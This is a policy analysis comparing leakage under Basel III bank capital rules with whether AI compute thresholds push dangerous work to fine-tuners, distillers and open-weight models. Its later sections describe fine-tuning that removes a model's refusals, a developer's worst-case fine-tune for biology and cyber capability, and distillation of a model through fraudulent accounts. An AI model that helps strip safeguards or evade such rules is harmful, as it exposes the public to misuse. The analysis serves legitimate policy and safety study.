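The Korean data cover only 28 percent of the corporate credit that regulated banks extend, leave out state-owned lenders, and contain no interest rates for individual loans. A more serious weakness is that the estimate of how much faster nonbank lending grew would include the effects of anything else that helped nonbanks from 2016 onwards, and the model's match to that estimate does not show which cause was responsible. The best evidence that the rules mattered comes from January 2018, when Korean regulators, worried about the fall in corporate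 lending, changed their formulas to favour corporate loans over household loans. Lee and colleagues report that bank credit to companies then recovered somewhat and nonbank credit dipped. If better technology alone had driven the growth in nonbank lending, it would probably not have reversed when the rules changed.

Korea's most important banks had to hold only one percentage point more capital than other banks, yet their credit growth was up to 20 points lower. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that gap with the extra capital alone and had to assume that supervisors also treated these banks more strictly. Under tiered laws such as those for frontier AI, the published requirement may therefore be a poor guide to the real burden on a firm in the top tier.

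Some lending disappears altogether. Galardo and Vacca used records of nearly all Italian bank loans to companies between 2009 and 2018, and compared banks that were short of capital when Basel III took effect in 2014 with banks that already had plenty. The banks short of capital lent less to risky companies and more to sound ones. Companies that depended on these banks could only partly switch to other lenders, and they invested less than their peers. The paper is a preliminary draft and covers only the first years of the reform. It also provides no way to tell whether the abandoned investments were any good, so the lost lending could be either a harm caused by the rule or what the rule was meant to achieve.

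The best-known American study, *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021), examined syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans shared among several lenders, from 1993 to 2014. It compared banks holding pieces of the same loan in the same year, so any difference in selling had to come from the banks rather than the borrower. Banks with less capital sold more, and nonbanks bought much of what they sold. When the banks behind a loan had one percentage point less capital on average, nonbanks' share of it was about 1.5 percentage points higher.

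Weak banks might sell loans for other reasons, so Irani and colleagues also looked for an unexpected change in requirements. In June 2012, American regulators published their version of Basel III, which treated mortgage servicing rights (contracts to collect mortgage payments for a fee) much more harshly than banks had anticipated. A bank that owned many of these contracts suddenly looked short of capital for reasons unrelated to its corporate loans. Over the next quarter, each additional percentage point of shortfall raised a bank's chance of selling its piece of a loan by 0.4 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 2.5 percent.

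In a footnote, they add that the nonbank share of a loan rose by 9.5 percentage points for each point of extra required capital. That is almost certainly 100 times too large, because the coefficient is 0.095, which comes to about 0.1 percentage points when converted the way they convert their other coefficients. The smaller number also fits their other results, since a 0.4-point increase in the chance of a sale could not move nearly a tenth of a loan to nonbanks within three months. So the effect in the part of the study that best isolates Basel III is real but small, and it was measured over only one quarter.

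Capital rules also explain only a limited part of the long-term trend. Nonbanks funded about 20 percent of outstanding syndicated term loans in 1993 and 70 percent in 2014. If a point of extra required capital constrains a bank as much as a point of lost capital, raising the requirement from 4 to 8.5 percent would increase the nonbank share by about 7 points, or by 19 points on the paper's highest alternative estimate. The actual rise was 50 points, and it accelerated between 2002 and 2006, before regulators had agreed on Basel III. Older capital rules may have displaced some of that lending, but much of the shift looks like diffusion.

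In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effects of regulation and technology on American mortgage lending. The nonbank share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared places where local banks were more and less exposed to four increases in the burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. Banks pulled back more where the burden was heavier, and nonbanks filled part of the gap. In their model, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of nonbank growth and technology, mostly online lending, for about 30 percent.

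This split is uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, a 2017 draft of the same research put the shares at up to 55 percent and 35 percent. In a later paper on mortgages, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues concluded that disruptions in the market where lenders resell their loans, such as central bank bond-buying, affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. The 60 percent attributed to regulation also includes the effects of lawsuits and a change of supervisor, so it does not measure the effect of Basel III alone.

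Lending can also move across borders. Zhou and Contessi (2024), in *International Spillovers from Changes in Capital Regulation*, studied the stress tests that American regulators introduced in 2009 to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Interest margins on cross-border loans arranged by the tested banks fell by 0.62 percentage points relative to those arranged by other banks, which suggests that the tested banks had become more willing to lend abroad. The effect was weaker where the rules covered a banking group's operations worldwide, or where the borrower's own country had also tightened its rules. However, the largest American banks had just received government support in 2009, which complicates the comparison.

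The British and Korean leakage rates differ partly because the British rate counts only foreign branches, while the Korean rate counts every lender that is not a regulated bank. Neither can be used as an estimate for AI. A Korean company that lost a bank loan could turn to an insurer that already had money to lend, but very few organisations outside the covered developers could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. It should be easier for other organisations to take on work that needs much less compute.

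### Who bears the risk now

Whether lending becomes dangerous when it moves depends on how the new lender is funded. Irani and colleagues divided nonbanks into stable ones, such as insurers and pension funds, and unstable ones, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, whose funding can vanish within days. They then followed loans through the 2008 crisis. When unstable nonbanks held ten percentage points more of a loan at the end of 2006, the loan was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have left the register by the end of 2008. The average for all loans was 66 percent. The borrowers did not replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. Credit did not shrink in this way when insurers and pension funds held the loans.

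Loans with more nonbank funding also lost more value in 2008. This may be because nonbanks had bought worse loans, but Irani and colleagues compared the borrowers' finances before the crisis and their performance during it, and found no sign of this. The larger problem is that these loans moved before Basel III, and private credit funds, which have grown so much since, often lock up their investors' money for years.

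Risk can also move from banks to their borrowers, even when the banks keep the loans. Wen (2021), in *Risk Migration from the Banking Industry to the Real Economy*, compared companies that borrowed from smaller banks with companies that borrowed from banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which faced the strictest version of Basel III. The larger banks' loans became relatively more expensive, and their borrowers then took more risks. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *The Unintended Consequence of Basel III* (2021), reports that over a 12-year period these borrowers concentrated their sales in fewer lines of business, spent relatively more on research and equipment, and became more likely to default. Wen's explanation is that companies with higher interest payments need higher returns, so they take more risks.

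Wen reports that bank size and pre-existing trends do not explain the results. But some of these measures, such as research spending, are doubtful signs of danger, because research is risky for a company but often good for everyone else. The evidence also falls well short of the summary's claim that the result is a growing threat to the global economy. The study shows that one group of borrowers became riskier relative to another, and the riskier group's banks now hold more capital against the losses. In the Italian results, by contrast, banks moved their lending towards safer companies.

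In mortgages, it is often unclear whether risk moved much. Chicago Booth notes that online lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee most ordinary American home loans. If a bank had made the same loan and passed it on to Fannie Mae, Fannie Mae would still have carried most of the default risk.

Corporate risk can also return to the banks through the nonbanks they fund. In the speech *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said that bank lending to nonbank financial firms had grown faster over the past decade than any other category of bank loan (Bowman, 2026). The capital rules encourage this lending by treating a bank's loan to a private credit fund more favorably than a direct loan to a creditworthy company.

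A fund might make $100 million of corporate loans using $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank. The investors absorb the first $60 million of losses, so the bank is safer than if it had made the loans itself. But it would still lose money if losses exceeded $60 million, and it no longer chooses the borrowers. Bowman thinks losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks. That seems reasonable for a fund like this one, but regulators cannot yet check how typical it is because their reporting forms put hedge funds, private equity funds, private credit funds and several other kinds of vehicle under one code. The Federal Reserve plans to make the largest banks report the assets, income and borrowing of the nonbanks they lend to.

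### Did the whole system become riskier?

Most of these studies did not try to measure total risk.

| Study | Did lending move? | Did risk move? | Did total risk rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiyar and colleagues | About a third, to foreign branches | To banks under other countries' rules | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | Most of it, to nonbanks | Probably, along with the loans | Not measured; the data include no crisis |
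| Irani and colleagues | Yes, but little in the Basel III test | To funds and insurers | Credit fell more in 2008 where unstable nonbanks held the loans |
| Buchak and colleagues | Partly | Often unclear | Not measured |
| Galardo and Vacca | Partly, and some disappeared | Banks took on safer borrowers | Not measured |
| Wen | Not studied | To the borrowers | Not measured |

Irani and colleagues come closest to showing whether nonbank lending is good or bad overall, but they say their results do not answer that question. Nonbanks may make a crisis worse and still be worth having for the credit they provide in other years.

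Evidence that the system became safer comes mainly from models. *Long-term bank lending and the transfer of aggregate risk* (Reiter and Zessner-Spitzenberg, 2023) bases its model on the fact that banks make long loans at interest rates they cannot easily raise later, so they bear the expected losses for years when a recession makes defaults more likely. Annual losses on American commercial loans rose from under 0.2 percent in 2006 to nearly 3 percent in late 2009. In the model, a thinly capitalised banking system collapses under such losses, while a well-capitalised one absorbs them and shields its borrowers. Moving from Basel II, the previous rules, to Basel III eliminates banking crises in the model and raises welfare. With a series of shocks that reproduces 2008 to 2010, the model produces a milder recession and no financial crisis under Basel III.

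However, "banks" in this model means every lender that relies heavily on borrowed money. The tougher rule applies to all of them and no lending can escape it, so the model supports the case for tougher capital rules but cannot test whether leakage undoes their benefit. The benefit itself is also disputed. Reiter and Zessner-Spitzenberg acknowledge that Elenev and colleagues, using a very similar model, found that the same reform lowered welfare.

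The Korean model does allow lending to move to nonbank lenders. When Lee and colleagues raised those lenders' costs to prevent them from growing, output fell by up to four times as much as it did under Basel III alone, and interest rates on corporate loans rose by up to six times as much. In the 2020 version, which set up the experiment slightly differently, output fell a little more than twice as much, so the exact multiple is unreliable. The direction is plausible, though, because leakage weakens the rule but also keeps credit available to companies that would otherwise lose it.

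How much the rule reduces risk depends on the leakage rate and the quality of the new lenders. At the British rate of 0.33, displaced loans would have to become three times as risky to cancel the rule's benefit. At a rate of 0.9, they would only have to become 11 percent riskier. Basel III has probably made the system safer, because banks hold more capital against what they kept and much of the rest went to investors who cannot withdraw at short notice. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and the new arrangement has not yet been through a crisis like that of 2008.

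### A bank that grew below the line

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion threshold that Wen used. Congress set that threshold in 2018. Before then, tougher federal standards applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law applied those standards automatically only to banks with at least $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose to require much less of them.

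The bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Rules for banks of its size let it leave those paper losses out of its capital ratio. Unlike larger banks, it also did not have to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and when customers learned of the losses, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

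The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the problems and act on them, and that looser rules after 2018 and less assertive supervision had made their work less effective. According to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎"利好"* (2026), a report in a Chinese financial newspaper, a later independent review by the consultancy Starling found that splitting authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks had weakened supervision. Bowman has responded by replacing committee decisions with individual responsibility.

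Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly in a tier where legislators had assumed that a failure would do limited damage. They were wrong, and the government had to guarantee all of the bank's deposits to stop the panic from spreading. The bank was always regulated, and there is little reason to think that technology companies chose it because larger banks faced stricter rules, so its growth was not leakage. A study of displaced lending alone would have missed the danger.

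Laws on frontier AI could fail in the same way. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government wait up to two years between reviews of the Act's thresholds. An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than the bank did.

### Banks, nonbanks and the rules in 2026

Bowman said in May that American banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025. Private credit had reached about $1.4 trillion, still only about 10 percent of corporate borrowing. Some funds faced a wave of withdrawal requests after several bankruptcies and amid investors' worries about loans to software companies that AI might put out of business, but banks kept lending to the funds.

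Bowman said there was "no mystery" about the cause of the change, which she attributed to some rules having become excessive for the risks involved. The research is less conclusive. Nonbanks were gaining market share before Basel III, and even in mortgages, where regulation is estimated to have played a large role, technology accounts for a substantial part of the change. A fall in the banks' share after 2015 is therefore not enough by itself to separate the effect of the rules from the earlier trend.

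The Federal Reserve is nevertheless relaxing the rules, partly because of this argument. Banking groups "fiercely campaigned" against a 2023 plan to raise large banks' capital requirements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed's Bowman Wants to See Banks Boost Small-Business Lending* (2026). The replacement, proposed in March 2026, would cut requirements by about 5 percent, whereas the earlier version could have raised them by 20 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Bowman told Congress in early December that the final rules would be ready by the end of the year.

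Other changes also favour the banks. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress tests that make the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The Board approved the changes by six votes to one, and they include averaging each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve is also considering adjusting its fixed dollar thresholds for inflation every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). This would keep rising prices from making small banks subject to rules meant for larger ones, but it would not address a bank that triples in size between adjustments.

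For corporate lending, the main change would cut the risk weight from 100 to 65 percent for companies that the bank itself judges to be investment grade, meaning unlikely to default. The $100 million loan that now needs $8.5 million of Tier 1 capital would need about $5.5 million. The Korean reversal in 2018 suggests that some lending would return to banks, but it may not be much, because the two kinds of lender mostly serve different customers. Bowman noted that business development companies, a type of private credit fund open to ordinary investors, make most of their loans at four percentage points or more above the benchmark interest rate, while large banks make most of theirs at two points or less. A lower risk weight for safe borrowers gives banks little reason to compete for riskier ones, and banks would hold less capital against the loans they already have.

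## Does dangerous work shift to those who modify existing models?

If compute thresholds push dangerous work elsewhere, modifying existing models should be one of the cheapest ways to continue it, because another company has already paid for the expensive part of the training. By contrast, a nonbank that takes over a bank's customer has to fund the whole loan itself.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much compute a developer needs for each of the four workarounds mentioned earlier. When they wrote, the main American rule was President Biden's executive order, and the state laws have since closed one of the gaps they found. The table compares their estimates with the current rules.

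| Route | What it adds | Compute needed | Does the EU count it? | Do the US state laws count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Skill at particular tasks; it can also remove refusals | Usually under 1 percent of the original run | Yes for the original developer; for anyone else, only above a third of the original run | Yes, if the same developer does it |
| Reuse, including distillation | Much of a stronger model's ability, in a smaller model | Roughly 10 to 40 percent of training from scratch | The new model's training counts, but not the teacher's | Only the new model's training, apparently |
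| Model expansion | A larger model that learns faster | 24 to 80 percent of training from scratch | Yes, old and new training together | Yes, if the same developer does it |
| More computation per request | Better answers from the same model | No extra training, but 100 to 1,000 times more per request | No | No |

### The European one-third test

Under Biden's order, a single developer could train a model just below the threshold, train it further on general data, and call the second stage fine-tuning. The order did not specify whether that stage counted. California and Illinois closed this gap. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to that of the original run. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same wording. A company that trains a model with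 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 is therefore over the threshold in both states.

Deciding what to do is harder when a second company modifies the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a modifier a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

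Suppose the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. A fine-tune using 1 percent of the original compute takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/33 of that threshold. At the rental prices assumed earlier, that fine-tune costs about $420,000, and one large enough to cross the threshold costs $14 million.

The Commission has a fallback for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. If the base model has systemic risk, they compare their own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The same fine-tune would then be only about 11 times too small, so the test is stricter for modifiers who don't know the original figure.

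The test also becomes easier to avoid as base models grow. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier would need to use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to meet it, costing about $230 million. That is more compute than it takes to become a frontier developer in California. The Commission chose a relative test because larger models take more compute to train on the same data, so a fixed figure would penalise people who modify them. This is fair to modifiers but an odd guide to risk, since small changes to the strongest models are probably the most worrying.

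The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test also isn't binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In principle, it could still decide that a much smaller fine-tune had changed a model significantly.

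Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure, 15 percent, and showed how they got there. They assumed that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, and that 2 percent is the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably tell from noise. The compute needed is then

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original,

or 14.4 percent more. By the same formula, the Commission's extra third lowers prediction error by about 4.2 percent, and a 1 percent fine-tune lowers it by only 0.15 percent.

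But the formula describes a model that gets more of the same broad training. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task would devote all the fine-tuning to it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions to their rule, including a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Any percentage threshold high enough to exempt ordinary fine-tuners will miss cases like that.

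A smaller gap exists near the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25. Yet neither company seems to owe the systemic-risk duties under the indicative test, unless the Commission intervenes, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used only 22 percent of the original compute. The same could happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

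### American rules for modifiers

California has no equivalent of the one-third test. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with 1 percent of the original compute does not meet that definition, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

The Illinois text omits California's explicit reference to the computing power that "the person has used". A lawyer might argue that the original developer's compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original run. That reading would turn thousands of small fine-tuners into frontier developers, which legislators surely did not want. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in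 all three states "materially identical".

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did include a test for modifiers. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30 percent of a base model's 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's ratio, but it would not have risen with the size of the base model. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Even if it had become law, it would not have covered the $420,000 fine-tune in the example, which used one-hundredth of the required compute.

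The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the model's weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. A frontier developer would have to publish a new transparency report before making such a change, but a customer who then used the fine-tuning service would have no obligations under the Act.

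That makes some sense, because a developer can't easily reconsider once it has opened a model to modification. But the drafting is muddled, because the bill uses the same term when it lists the computing that counts towards 10^26, and releasing a model's weights requires no training. The Under Secretary's criteria would have to clarify the term.

### How much danger a fine-tune adds

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals of harmful requests or by adding new knowledge or skills. Developers usually add these refusals near the end of training, using little compute. Further training can remove them with similarly little compute, and the model will then output any harmful information it already contains. Adding dangerous knowledge or skills that the model lacks is harder.

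Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, it trained a version to stop refusing requests and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on practice hacking contests. The modified model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

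This is better evidence than most because few attackers could match the skills and equipment of the people who did the training. But OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it. The comparison also depends on o3, which newer models have overtaken. A fine-tune that adds little to a weak base model could matter a great deal on one that is already close to a dangerous level.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a training dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, equal to less than 0.1 percent of the original training data. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected only by safety training at the end. So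 a small fine-tune unlocks knowledge a model already has much more easily than it supplies knowledge the model lacks. The filtered models could still use dangerous information provided to them, for instance through a search tool, which weakens the protection considerably.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more capable in subjects where a stronger model supplies the examples. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and without R1's examples.

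If each example ran to 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the fine-tune used 16 billion tokens. Qwen had trained the base model on 18 trillion. The modification would then have taken about 0.09 percent of the original compute, nearly 400 times less than the Commission's threshold. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, and a teacher model that refuses to help with weapons will not readily write training examples about them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a modification using less than a third of the original compute leaves a model essentially the same.

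### Distillation and hidden teachers

DeepSeek's experiment was an example of distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. Part of their evidence is that some student models are about ten times smaller than their teachers, but smaller students are often weaker too. In the most direct comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In reinforcement learning, they found savings of about tenfold when a trained agent helped a new one catch up, but only two- to fivefold when the new agent had to surpass the old one.

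Under the European guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including examples it later discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that generated the data. Suppose a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP has 500 billion parameters and generates 100 billion tokens of training data, which takes about 10^23 FLOP. A student model trained on that data with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have a total of 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold.

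A company could try to exploit this by keeping the teacher off the market and selling only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call the teacher an "incognito" model. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes the same tactic for a company that never offers its teacher in the EU, and warns that it may fail because the Commission can also classify the student by its capabilities. Under its guidelines, the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A teacher built to train a commercial student might well meet that test, although the guidelines do not discuss that case.

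Keeping a teacher model private would only partly shield a company from the American state rules. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. If its revenue is high enough, it needs a safety framework that covers internal use. The student model would not need a transparency report, because it falls below the threshold.

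New York's original RAISE Act covered models made by distilling a frontier model (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). This rule was narrow because the Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. An amendment later removed the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the clause will never apply to anyone.

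Distillation also happens on a large scale without the consent of the teacher model's developer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google's threat intelligence team reported in the same month that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini to try to copy the model's reasoning.

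These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and they count the queries sent to the teacher model without measuring how much the student models improved. Counting the compute used to generate the answers toward a threshold would make almost no difference. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher model had the 500 billion parameters assumed above, the total would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the European threshold.

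### Bigger models and longer thinking

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 percent in training operations. A developer that saved half could use 9 × 10^25 operations to build the equivalent of a model trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^26. Both the European guidelines and the state laws count a developer's old and new training together, so the advantage comes only from the saving. Most of the experiments used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the saving may differ for frontier models.

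Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the thresholds for developers who use these techniques, to a tenth of the usual level for distilled models and as low as a fifth for expanded ones. This would be difficult to administer, because nearly every developer reuses something from its earlier models, and a regulator would have to decide how much compute each kind of reuse had saved.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more computation on each request, for example by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and programming, the trade-off extends further, with 100,000 to a million times more computation per request replacing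 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

They doubt that many developers would avoid a threshold this way, because every request would become far more expensive. That is a good argument for a chatbot with millions of users, but a much weaker one for someone who needs a model to find one serious software flaw, since a single answer can be worth paying a lot for.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected this kind of reasoning to bring more companies to the frontier and make it harder for regulators to know whom to watch. Thresholds do cover part of it, because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length counts as training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend using thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to measure how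 capable a model is.

### Would people modify models anyway?

All four routes save money even where no law exists. In the earlier example, training the base model from scratch would cost about $42 million and fine-tuning it costs $420,000, a saving of more than $41 million. Complying with European rules for a model of roughly that size is estimated to cost a little over €1 million, so avoiding them would add less than 3 percent to the saving. Hardly anyone would choose fine-tuning over training a new model to avoid that compliance cost.

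The timing also suggests that compute thresholds did not drive developers to modify existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, seven months before the European duties began and before any known model had crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Laboratories also have an obvious motive for distillation that is unrelated to these thresholds, which is to catch up with competitors. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A laboratory trying to avoid regulation would have no reason to move that quickly.

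Most of this activity looks like diffusion. To show that a threshold had increased it, researchers would need to find a change that low cost alone cannot explain. The one-third test allows a fairly clean check, because the Commission published the figure in July 2025. If modifiers are avoiding the threshold, the number of fine-tunes using 30 to 33 percent of the original compute should have risen since then, with fewer than expected just above one-third. However, few modifications are anywhere near that size, so there may have been little activity for the test to displace so far.

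Testing for a shift to distillation would need a different comparison. Developers planning training runs just above 10^25 FLOP have a reason to switch to smaller, distilled models in Europe, while those planning much smaller runs do not. If the first group switched more than the second after August 2025, the rule would be a likely cause, especially if the first group distilled its models from larger ones it never sold. Researchers would need to know how each developer trained its models, which companies rarely publish.

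A threshold could also lead to more modification by raising demand for modified models, much as tighter bank rules in Korea made lending more attractive for companies the rules didn't cover. If a law leads covered developers to refuse more requests, people who want those answers have more reason to look for modified models. A jump in downloads of models with refusals removed, soon after covered developers began refusing more, would be evidence of this. The jump would have to be larger than any caused by the release of a better base model, which happens every few months.

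### What the base developer can still control

Every modifier needs a base model, and defenders of thresholds can reply that the law already covers the developer who made it. The European guidelines partly rest on this idea. The Commission justifies the one-third test by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. By implication, the provider should foresee what smaller ones can do and include them in its own risk assessment. On this view, a fine-tune using 1 percent of the original compute has not escaped the rule, because the base developer was supposed to plan for it. (Who should pay if a modified version causes harm is a separate question.)

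The reply is strongest when the base developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer can then inspect the training data, test the modified model and close a customer's account. It may also count as the modifier, because the Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who carried out a modification. If anyone can download the model, the developer can assess the danger only before release. The American state laws also require less of those they cover, mainly disclosure.

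Regulating the base developer doesn't work if that developer is outside the rules, either because it trained below the threshold or because it operates elsewhere. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a modifier who wants an unregulated base doesn't have to use a very old one. The European Commission partly addresses the problem of foreign models. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the second company takes on the provider's duties. This protects European customers, but a criminal who downloads the same weights for private use doesn't become a provider, because they aren't selling anything.

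## Do open-weight and smaller models carry dangerous capabilities past the rules?

What people outside the rules can do by modifying a model depends on the best model they can download. Open-weight models have been improving quickly, and so have models small enough to run on a home computer. Both trends give people whom compute thresholds don't cover access to capable systems, though the thresholds may not have caused either trend.

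### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well or better and the day the open model's weights were published. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

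Closed models improve in jumps with each release, so a small difference in score can look large when measured in days. Kimi and Ergo are only 14 points apart, on a scale where the leading closed model scores 368, yet those points account for an 84-day difference in lag. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Release approval could also distort the figure, because if a government holds back a closed model for two months, the measured lag shrinks by up to two months even though the open-weight models are no better.

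Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. Hacking skill deserves a separate measure because it is the danger governments watch most closely. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before.

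Government testers found a slightly smaller gap for earlier models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two of them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in cyber ability to one from February 2026. Those are lags of about six and four months.

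The measured gap between open and closed models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a much larger gap on tests with private questions than on public tests. A likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
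|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
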